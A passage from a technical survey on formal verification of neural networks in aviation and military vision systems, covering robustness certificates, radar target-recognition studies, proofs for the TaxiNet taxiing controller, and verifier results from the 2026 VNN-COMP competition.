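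c(x) ≥ 0.5 ⇒ f(x) ≠ "no runway"

A verifier could prove this connection between the hidden neurons and the answer. It couldn't prove that c detects markings, so engineers would have to test that on labelled photographs. If c stays low for worn markings, the property doesn't cover them. The property must also limit the images, for example to those a generator can produce. If any pixel values are allowed, the verifier will probably find noise for which c is high and the answer is wrong.

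Properties like this were difficult even to write down until recently. Most verifiers read their tasks in a language called VNN-LIB, and version 1.0 could refer only to the inputs and outputs of a single network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that can also refer to hidden layers, to several inputs and outputs, and to several networks at once. The hidden-layer feature is meant for encoders and attention mechanisms, but a property over concepts could use it too.

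Support for several networks matters most for images. Under version 1.0, researchers had to merge a generator and a classifier into one file, so the file they verified wasn't the one that would run on the aircraft. In version 2.0, they can leave the classifier unchanged and require that its input equal the generator's output. This takes one equation per pixel value, or 3,072 for a small colour image. Version 2.0 also has an exact grammar and a mathematical definition of what each property means. Verifiers had accepted incompatible variants of version 1.0.

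Version 2.0 still offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so engineers have to put the sines and divisions of a camera formula into an additional network file or into limits they calculate in advance. Adoption has been quick. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new language, and four in the second track were available only in that language.

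### From an operational design domain to an input set

An operational design domain determines which images a network has to handle, which none of these methods does. It is a written description of the conditions in which a system should work. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning treats it as one of the new concepts that data-driven systems require. For a landing camera, it might specify daytime approaches to a dry paved runway, with at least five kilometres of visibility, between 300 and 3,000 metres from touchdown.

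A verifier can't use this description directly. The distance is already a range of numbers, but "by day" has to become limits on the brightness and the position of the sun. Engineers then need a model of how each condition changes the pixels, which again means choosing between formulas, scans and generators. A wet runway, for example, differs from a dry one mainly in its reflections, so a model without reflections would produce nearly the same image for both. The description also leaves out much that will appear in camera images, such as tyre marks, a vehicle on the runway or dirt on the lens.

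Separate limits for each condition may not be enough either. In the landing study by Li, Yang and colleagues, the perception system worked poorly in normal light when the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare hid the points that the network looks for. In much dimmer light, sun at the same angles helped, and the system worked reliably. A rule that only required good light would have allowed the conditions that caused glare and excluded the dimmer ones in which the system worked at those angles.

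The written description is still useful because it stops engineers from choosing the input set to suit the proof. The program that Li, Yang and colleagues used removes lighting conditions until it can prove correctness for the rest, which took 12 rounds for the landing system. Engineers could use an operational design domain agreed in advance to check whether the remaining conditions are the ones in which the aircraft has to land.

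## What a robustness certificate says about a target-recognition classifier

Local robustness to small pixel changes is the easiest image property to state because it needs no model of the camera or the scene. Automatic target recognition (ATR) programs identify the type of vehicle or other object in a sensor image. They seem an obvious military use for robustness proofs, because an opponent has good reason to interfere with what the sensor receives.

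Let x be an image, c the label that the network f gives it, and ε a small number. The network is locally robust at x if

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i ⇒ f(x′) = c

The images x′ that meet the input condition form the "ε-ball" around x. Pixel brightness usually has 256 levels, which programs rescale to the range from 0 to 1, so ε = 2/255 lets every pixel become up to two levels lighter or darker, a change people can hardly see.

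A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the highest. A verifier therefore has to show that the margin

score of c − score of j

stays positive throughout the ball for every other class j. With ten classes, that means nine margins. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, positive lower bounds on all the margins are enough. The result is a robustness certificate for that one image.

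### Deterministic, statistical and patch certificates

The verifiers described so far give deterministic certificates, meaning that if the verifier is implemented correctly, the classifier assigns the same label to every image in the ball. But these verifiers can take many minutes per image, so developers run them on test images before a system enters service.

Certificates are much faster to compute for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. This constant, L, limits how strongly a function can amplify a change in its input. If the smallest margin is 3 and L is 10 for every margin, a change of size 0.2 can lower the margin by at most 2, and the label is safe against any change smaller than 3/10 = 0.3. Size here usually means the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks that limit L by design, points out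 that such a certificate takes only one run of the network, so a system could compute one for every image during a flight. For ordinary networks, the limits on L that hold for all inputs are often much too loose to be useful.

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size or design, but its guarantee is statistical. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and lets the network's answers vote. A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how much. If the winning label has a share p of the vote over all possible noisy copies, it keeps winning for every change with a Euclidean length below

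R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 · 1.28 = 0.32.

Nobody can run the network on all possible noisy copies, so the program has to estimate p. The procedure in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses a first sample to pick the likely winner and a second to calculate a lower limit for p at a chosen confidence. If this limit is not above one half, the program abstains. At 99.9% confidence, each attempt has at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a false certificate. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the network alone, so the aircraft would have to run the network many times for every image.

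An opponent who sticks something onto a vehicle changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, which takes the image out of any small ε-ball. Patch certificates cover this case. They guarantee that a patch of a given size can't change the label, whatever it shows and wherever it is, but they don't cover a faint change across the whole image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) obtains them by interval arithmetic, letting the pixels under the patch take any value while the others stay fixed. A 5 by 5 pixel patch fits into a 32 by 32 pixel image in 784 positions, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

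### Reading a certified accuracy

Researchers summarise the certificates for a test set as certified accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly and that are provably locally robust. Ladner and colleagues report it for six image classifiers, one of which sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes such as ship, truck and frog. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images, with ε = 2/255. The classifier's standard accuracy was 83.54% and its certified accuracy was 66.04%. The verifier left 6.58% of the images undecided.

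The other shares follow by subtraction, if the network labelled all the undecided images correctly.

| Share of images | Result | What it means for a user |
|---|---|---|
| 66.04% | correct and proved robust | no change within ε can cause an error |
| 6.58% | correct but undecided | a harmful change may or may not exist |
| 10.92% | correct, with a counterexample | a barely visible change causes an error |
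| 16.46% | wrong | the network fails without any interference |

If an opponent made the worst possible change within ε to every image, the network would still classify between 66.04% and 72.62% of them correctly. Certified accuracy is the lower end of this range, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out.

The undecided images matter when a buyer compares two networks. A wider version of the same network has a standard accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28%, almost six points lower than the original's, with 14.33% of images undecided. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be the more robust of the two.

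All six networks had gone through certified training. Besides fitting the network to the training images, this method computes guaranteed margins over the ball around each image, typically by interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to raise those margins. This makes the network more robust and easier to verify. The method used here, MTL-IBP, combines the guaranteed margins with the results of simulated attacks.

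Training a network to withstand larger changes greatly reduces its standard accuracy. When developers trained the narrower design for ε = 8/255, its standard accuracy was 57.19% and its certified accuracy was 35.49%. Both figures also depend on the images being classified. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 83.65% at a radius of 0.25 for a network with 89.1% standard accuracy, but that network classified small grayscale images of clothing.

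### Radar images of military vehicles

Much of the public research on automatic target recognition uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received at many points along an aircraft's path to make an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The usual test data are the MSTAR images of ground vehicles from the 1990s, which include the 2S1, a Soviet self-propelled howitzer. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier*, studied a network with 99.09% accuracy on MSTAR and lowered that accuracy by adding calculated noise to the images.

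No one appears to have published certified accuracy figures for MSTAR, or for infrared or aerial images of military targets. Military laboratories may have unpublished results. The public studies instead measure accuracy under particular attacks.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten MSTAR vehicle classes. It compared randomized smoothing over 100 noisy copies with a new method, in which a generative network draws the vehicle as it might appear on radar from other angles and the classifier votes on these views. One attack, PGD, searches for a harmful change within an ε-ball, and another adds artificial radar reflections to the vehicle. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

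| | No defence | Smoothing, σ = 0.002 | Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | Ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.00% | 99.45% | 20.00% | 94.72% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.04% | 59.63% | 20.36% | 95.45% |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 20.55% | 94.18% |
| Three added reflections | 30.51% | 27.64% | 16.18% | 85.63% |

(Brignac and colleagues state that they used 500 images, but the percentages fit 550. The attack results without a defence seem to count only the 495 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.)

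These results put an upper limit on certified accuracy, because an image with a known counterexample can't have a certificate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.005 is little more than one brightness step. The attack succeeded on every image at that ε, so the undefended classifier's certified accuracy is zero there and at the larger ε of 2/255. High accuracy on clean radar images is therefore not evidence of robustness.

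Smoothing with σ = 0.02 made the classifier stable under the PGD attack but too inaccurate to be useful. Its accuracy stayed near 20% with or without the attack, about what a classifier would score on ten equally common classes if it recognised only two of them.

Brignac and colleagues give no certified radii for smoothing, but the formula for R implies they would be small. Even if all 100 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.933, which limits R to 1.5σ. For σ = 0.002, this is 0.003, less than one brightness step in a single pixel. These results don't show that smoothing is unsuitable for radar, because they come from an existing classifier, and one trained on noisy images, as is common with smoothing, might tolerate much more noise.

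The generated views gave far better results under attack but did not guarantee robustness. Brignac and colleagues leave open how the method would perform against an attacker who plans for it. Attackers have broken many defences that had only passed tests, which is a major reason to want certificates.

An opponent on the ground can influence radar echoes but can't edit the pixels of the resulting image. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) therefore altered the radar signal before the program turned it into an image. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they simulated 715,000 images of cylinders, cones and two other shapes. Their training methods, which included training on altered signals, made the classifier more robust and more accurate, but they too tested robustness without proving it. A proof of robustness to changes in the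 signal would have to carry bounds through the calculation that forms the image. The sum over the echoes is linear, so it is easy to bound, but the program then takes the magnitude and logarithm of each pixel, which are nonlinear and harder to bound.

Aerospace researchers have checked local robustness for tasks that don't involve military targets. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025) covers networks that classify faults in the reaction wheels that turn a satellite. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) applies formal methods to an image classifier under development at Airbus.

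### What changes a real target image

An ε of 2/255 allows each pixel to change by less than 1% of the brightness range. According to Goodwin and colleagues, a target's radar signature varies with the environment, the sensor's settings, the viewing geometry, clutter, and the target's shape and materials. Most of these cause much larger changes than this ε allows.

Speckle is the grainy pattern that appears in radar images when echoes from many small reflectors within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other. In an image without averaging, the intensity of a uniform field varies by about as much as its mean. Speckle is stronger in bright areas, whereas randomized smoothing adds the same amount of noise everywhere.

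When a vehicle turns by a few degrees, its bright reflections move to other pixels and its radar shadow changes shape, so the new image lies far outside the ε-ball around the old one. A proof for a range of angles needs a property defined in terms of viewpoint, like those for runway cameras. Fog reduces the contrast of an entire aerial or infrared image, and a camouflage net can change most of the pixels on the vehicle. A patch certificate might cover a single added reflector, but it would cover the three separate reflections in the MSTAR experiment only if it allowed for several patches.

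Robustness can be harmful when decoys are used. If a network has a robustness certificate for an image of a tank, and an inflatable copy produces an image within the same ε-ball, the certificate guarantees that the network will classify the copy as a tank too. More generally, a network can't be robust to a difference that it needs to tell two objects apart.

Vehicle types that were not in the training data create a different problem. A classifier with ten classes gives one of its ten labels to any image, including one of a civilian tractor, unless its designers add a way to reject unknown objects. That image may well lie far from any boundary between classes, in which case it would get a robustness certificate even though its label is wrong.

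### From robust to correct

Local robustness means only that a classifier's label stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a given image, so a robustness certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. A program that answered "tank" to every image would be robust at every image for every ε. Certified accuracy counts only images that are both certified robust and correctly labelled by the classifier, which is possible because people have labelled the test images in advance. New images in operation have no such labels, and a certificate for one can hold whether the classifier's label is right or wrong.

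*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) shows that an opponent can make barely visible changes to an image that give it both a wrong label and a large certified radius. The certificates are still valid, because they cover inputs close to the altered image. Vo and colleagues, some of whom are from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, advise caution in using a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

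Even in the CIFAR-10 example, the proofs cover only inputs close to 6,604 particular photographs. The 66.04% figure is also an estimate for new photographs, with a sampling error of about one percentage point, but only if they come from the same source as the test images. Radar images from another season, sensor or country may not resemble the test set closely enough for the estimate to apply.

Unlike a test, a certificate rules out every attack within its stated limits, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound under those limits, while accuracy measured under a known attack can fall if someone finds a better one. This protection matters if an opponent can tamper slightly with the data between the sensor and the classifier. It also covers small accidental differences, for example from image compression, as long as they stay within ε. The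 undefended MSTAR classifier failed after changes of about one brightness step, and a buyer would want to know about such a weakness even if no opponent could alter the pixels.

A certificate can also be limited to the mistakes that matter most. The University of York describes "targeted robustness", which means that one specified wrong label can't occur within a given distance of the input. If a ten-class classifier includes ambulances and rocket launchers, a verifier could try to prove that no small change to an image of an ambulance gets it labeled a rocket launcher. This requires a positive lower bound on one margin instead of nine, so it can succeed on images for which full local robustness fails.

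Certified accuracy is most useful for choosing between candidate networks, provided that they are all tested on the same images with the same ε, verifier and time limit. The comparison also has to include standard accuracy, because a force that worries more about fog and unfamiliar vehicles than about altered pixels might reasonably prefer a network that makes fewer ordinary errors, even if it has fewer certificates.

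## The aircraft taxiing network as a test of vision verification

A robustness certificate covers one image, but a camera that helps to steer an aircraft produces a stream of images, each affected by earlier steering. Researchers have repeatedly studied this problem with TaxiNet, a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, p, in metres, and its heading error, θ, the angle between the aircraft and the line. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer.

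The task is a good first test because its safety property is defined by the aircraft's position and heading, not by pixels. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives Boeing's requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and keep its heading error within 35 degrees, because it would be difficult to manoeuvre from a larger angle. Boeing's network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Its estimates are wrong by an average of 1.2 metres for position and 7.9 degrees for heading.

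Most of the proofs concern a much smaller network for the same task. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The images show the view from the right wing of a Cessna 208B that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A program crops each image, turns it grey, shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels and shifts the brightness so that the average is always the same. The network therefore receives only 128 numbers and can't tell whether the whole scene has become lighter or darker. The controller applies the rule

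steering angle = −0.74 · p − 0.44 · θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the controller steers back by 3.7 + 4.4 = 8.1 degrees. The edges of the runway are 10 metres from the line.

### A generator joined to the controller

Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generator to produce the small images from four numbers: p, θ and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the perception network and controller gives a single function from these four numbers to a steering angle. A verifier can handle this function much like a collision-avoidance network.

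The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway. The first generator used convolutional layers, which most verifiers couldn't process at the time, so the researchers trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. They had trained the generator with latent values between −1 and 1, but in early results it often drew faulty images near those limits, so they restricted the proof to values between −0.8 and 0.8, which leaves 64% of the original latent area. They report that this restriction hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images. The ±0.8 limit doesn't correspond to any stated range of airport conditions.

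The researchers divided all positions within 11 metres of the line and headings within 30 degrees of its direction into 16,384 cells, each covering 17 centimetres of position and about half a degree of heading. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any permitted latent values could produce. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next, as in the HCAS proof.

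They established two results for a controller that updates its steering once per second. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a fairly small heading error will stay on it. The undecided starting points on the runway are close to the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. And if the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it will reach a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and remain there. (Two later papers give 20 and 22 seconds for essentially the same calculation, so the exact time depends on the implementation.)

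These results hold for every image that the generator can produce with the permitted latent values, even if those values change at every step. They don't show that the aircraft would stay on the runway with a real camera, or even with the simulator's own images. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, but they didn't prove that the network responds similarly to both. The responses might differ, since they cite earlier stress tests in which researchers found sequences of image noise that made such a network steer off the runway. Those tests don't contradict the proof, because the generator doesn't produce the noisy images. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest that future work could allow some noise around each generated image and cover other weather and times of day.

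### Error statistics in place of a generator

Păsăreanu and colleagues, who included a Boeing researcher, analysed the full-size network without using the generator. They ran it on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing, for which the true position and heading were known. To count the network's mistakes, they divided positions into five classes, from far left to far right, and headings into three. The table shows the results for headings.

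| True heading | Images | Network's answer: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The position estimates were no better. When the aircraft was far to the left, the network placed it in the centre in 38% of the images. (Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network never confuses the two sides of the line, but their counts include eight such images.)

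The model replaces the camera and the network with these percentages. At each step it draws an estimated position and an estimated heading at random, applies the controller's rules and moves the aircraft to its next class. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the exact probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. This takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. A network a thousand times larger would take no longer, because the model uses only the network's error percentages.

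A hand calculation from the published model gives an aircraft that is centred and straight a 39% chance of making an unnecessary turn at the next step, and about a 0.9% chance of having left the taxiway after three moves. These figures come from a very coarse model of an experimental network, but they show why a proof about the 128-pixel network shouldn't reassure anyone about Boeing's.

The percentages are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure. This was much slower, and within a two-hour limit they could analyse only three moves, the fewest that can take an aircraft from the centre of the taxiway past its edge.

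This analysis therefore supports only statistical conclusions about the real system. It uses the actual network, but it assumes that images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images, and it can't rule out a failure. It also treats errors at successive steps as independent. If a shadow causes an error on one image, it will probably cause a similar error on the next, and repeated errors in the same direction could take an aircraft off the taxiway.

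*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this. It splits Boeing's images into bright and dark ones, calculates error rates for each group, and analyses 20 steps in constant light. A run in the dark then has the error rates of dark images throughout, instead of an average over both groups. Errors within the same lighting are still independent in the model.

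Sampling can also test stricter requirements than staying on the runway. *SAVER* (2024) started the simulated Cessna 5 metres off the line with a heading error of 10 degrees and added random noise to every pixel of the small images. The system failed the requirement that, after 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft be within one metre of the line with a probability of at least 90%. The runway's edge is much farther from the line than one metre, so this is a failure of accuracy rather than safety.

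### A guard that rejects images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard to the model. It uses rules that an earlier method extracted from the network, which match patterns of neuron values typical of errors above one metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system rejects it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system aborts, which for a taxiing aircraft can simply mean slowing down or alerting an operator.

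The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images. Among these, the network classified the heading correctly in 76% of cases, up from 70%, and the position in 66%, up from 62%. By the same hand calculation, this improvement lowers the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves from about 0.9% to 0.4%. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that aborts were rare, but this result again assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next. If each new image has a 17.9% chance of rejection, the probability of three rejections in a row is only 0.6%. However, glare that spoils one image is likely to spoil the next two as well, so on a sunny day the system might stop far more often than the model predicts.

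The guard needs access to the network's neurons but not a proof about them. Cofer and others had already studied run-time assurance for learning-based taxiing in 2020. That same year, Seshia and others used the toolkit VerifAI to analyse and redesign a taxiing system. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that VerifAI can find counterexamples but can't guarantee safety.

### Tighter proofs with the same generator

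Later work on the small network has mostly improved the calculation rather than the generator. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found that the original method overestimates where the aircraft can go because it combines steering angles and headings that never occur together, and because it rounds the result outwards to whole cells after each step. The HCAS proof overestimates for the same two reasons.

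Cai and colleagues reduced the first error by using exact star sets to track how the steering depends on the aircraft's state. They reduced the second by analysing two control steps at once, so they rounded half as often. The computed region around the centre in which the aircraft finally remains shrank from 661 cells to 240. The aircraft's behaviour is unchanged, but the smaller region makes a proof more likely to succeed when the runway is narrower or the starting conditions are worse. As before, the proof covers only generated images.

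ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that rounding makes safety harder to prove when the controller updates its steering more often, even though more frequent updates should make an aircraft easier to control.

| Steering updates per second | Cells verified as safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
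| continuous (new method) | 84% |

At 100 updates per second, the aircraft moves at most 2.5 centimetres sideways between updates, but the calculation may add a whole cell of 17 centimetres. After one second, rounding alone could widen the region by 17 metres, well past the edge of the runway.

The new method avoids frequent rounding by treating the steering as continuous. In each cell it replaces the joined network with a linear formula and an error margin:

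A · x + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ A · x + b + upper margin

Here x is the input and f(x) is the network's output. Standard tools can then follow the aircraft's motion without running the network at every step. The margins came from observed differences between the formula and the network, so a verifier still had to prove that they hold everywhere in each cell. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum left about 80% of the cells undecided, in some cases after 12 hours. They proved most of the others but also found a few counterexamples, which exceeded the margins by about 5%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened the margins by 10%, which lowered the verified share to 83%, but most of the checks still didn't finish. The figures for continuous steering therefore hold only if the margins do, which nobody has proved for most cells.

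These unfinished checks became a competition benchmark called LinearizeNN, which Ladner and colleagues list in the main track for 2026. The network has four inputs and about 203,000 parameters. Because version 1.0 of the property language couldn't compare outputs with inputs, the benchmark adds a connection that carries the inputs to the network's last layers. A verifier that solves one task proves that the linear formula and its margins are right in one cell. This is one step towards proving that the aircraft stays on the runway, and it covers only images from the generator.

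Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, instead improved the image model. Their model's latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof over a range of values would refer to actual conditions. The model has almost exactly the same number of parameters as Katz, Corso and colleagues' generator, but its typical pixel error was about a fifth lower on simulator images held back from training. They didn't run a new taxiing proof with it, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces.

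### From a taxiway to landing and targeting

A taxiway is about as simple as a useful camera scene can be, and verification quickly gets harder with more complex scenes. Akinwande and colleagues also worked on emergency braking, in which a car must stop before an obstacle. The state still consists of two numbers, distance and speed, but the colour images have 24 times as many values as the taxiing images, and the best image model's pixel error was nearly four times as large. After 550 hours on a high-end GPU, 18% of the cells were still unresolved, almost all because the program hadn't reached them yet.

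Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one to get their results. In ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original. But the convolutional network's distance estimates were wrong by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for the original. Developers who want a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

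Landing adds dimensions, because describing the position and orientation of an aircraft on approach takes at least six numbers. Dividing the range of each into 128 intervals, as in the taxiing proof, would give 4.4 trillion cells. The view also changes much more, from a runway that fills a few pixels to one that fills the image, so the images can't all be shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. If a guard rejects too many images, a taxiing aircraft can stop, but a landing aircraft has to climb away and try again. Engineers would have to show that this is safe from every point of the approach.

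The taxiing results rely on feedback, which is the main problem in applying them to targeting. An error of a metre in one TaxiNet estimate is tolerable because the controller can correct it using the next image. A weapon that steers towards a target also corrects its course this way, but new images may not correct a mistake about what the target is, since a decoy can look like a tank in all of them. An image generator for targets would need latent variables for vehicle types, camouflage and damage, and an opponent would look for conditions outside their ranges. Relying on error statistics would be no safer, because an opponent who learns which images the network misclassifies can make them more common.

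## How large a network today's verifiers can handle

The network in the taxiing proofs receives 128 numbers per image, while Boeing's own network receives 216,000. How far verifiers are from handling Boeing's network depends on whether size is measured in parameters (weights and biases), neurons or inputs. In the 2026 competition, verifiers proved properties of some very large networks and ran out of time on much smaller ones.

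### What the running time depends on

For a verifier that uses branch and bound,

running time = number of cases × time per case

The number of parameters mainly affects the time each case takes. With ten times as many parameters, one round of bound propagation takes very roughly ten times as long and needs more memory. The number of cases can grow much faster, because each further split on a ReLU can double it, so ten more splits can produce about a thousand times as many.

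A verifier only has to split on unstable neurons, which are those that can be either active or inactive within the given input set. Relusplitter, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, isolates this effect. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The toy network from earlier shows how this is possible. Suppose the number z that enters a neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is then always active and outputs z, but the expression

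2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, and both of its ReLUs are unstable. The function hasn't changed, yet a verifier now has two neurons on which it may have to split.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input range. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 pieces, which is manageable. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each one once gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces, a number with 925 digits. However, only the inputs that the property allows to vary need to be split. For example, an aviation benchmark from Collins Aerospace uses networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. They take 400 to 800 sensor readings, but the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of them change. Seven tools decided all 62 tasks in the benchmark.

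The size of the input set and the kind of operation also matter. A wider range of inputs makes more neurons unstable. A ReLU consists of two straight lines, each of which a verifier can treat exactly, but transformers multiply computed values by one another, and a verifier can only bound the product approximately.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winner, performed on ten of the competition's thirty benchmarks.

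| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Counter-example | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Component lifetime | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
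| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Cut-down YOLO detector | – | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(The overview by Ladner and colleagues gives a parameter range for the YOLO detector that seems to belong to another benchmark, so the table leaves it out.)

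The number of parameters is a poor predictor of the results. The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table but have the largest share of undecided tasks. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero, and the networks have only two inputs. Five tools decided every task for the lattice networks.

The VGG-16 results look the most surprising. This network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and its properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a 3-by-3-pixel window, so changing one pixel affects the neurons at only 9 of 50,176 positions. The other neurons in that layer keep their original outputs, and the verifier can treat them as constants. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most neurons there stay in one state. The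 last three layers hold about nine tenths of the parameters but have fewer than 10,000 neurons, so they make each case slower to bound without adding many possible splits.

Allowing every input value to change, even slightly, affects nearly every neuron in the first layer, and a proof depends on the change being small enough to leave most of those neurons stable. The TinyImageNet classifier has this difficulty even though it has only a fortieth as many parameters as VGG-16.

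In the table, a task counts as decided if the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. Finding a counterexample only requires running the network many times, which works at almost any size. The Collins Aerospace row therefore shows that tools can find counterexamples on an input of 1.2 million numbers, but not that they can find proofs at that size.

The people who proposed the benchmarks also chose the tasks. For the TinyImageNet classifier and the transformers, they removed tasks that a simple bound calculation could prove, so the shares would be higher for ordinary images. Time limits range from 30 seconds for the fully connected classifiers to an hour for each Collins Aerospace task.

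Verifiers have become much faster, as the ACAS Xu and taxiing results show. In 2017 Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per ACAS Xu network to prove property 1 and ran out of time on four networks. PyRAT now proves it on each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds, not counting start-up, although on much faster hardware. The taxiing benchmark came from cells in which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had to leave most checks unfinished in 2024, some after 12 hours. Two years later, α,β-CROWN and seven other verifiers decided all 60 tasks within the limit of 15 minutes per task.

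### The ranking, and a verifier written with AI

A tool earns up to 100 points per benchmark, so the maximum in the main track was 2,400. The first four of thirteen tools were:

| Tool | Points | Tasks decided, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN won the previous year's competition, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, among seven entrants, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

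Vibecheck is a new verifier from Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. They made it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from a person's instructions in ordinary language. Most of its methods had already been published, but Wehbe and Bak think its branch-and-bound solver for GPUs may be new. Vibecheck came second in the extended track too, and lost no points for incorrect answers in the main track.

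This suggests that a small team can now build a competitive verifier quickly, which would help a manufacturer or authority that wants a second tool to check the first. It is weaker evidence that such a tool is safe to rely on, because the competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

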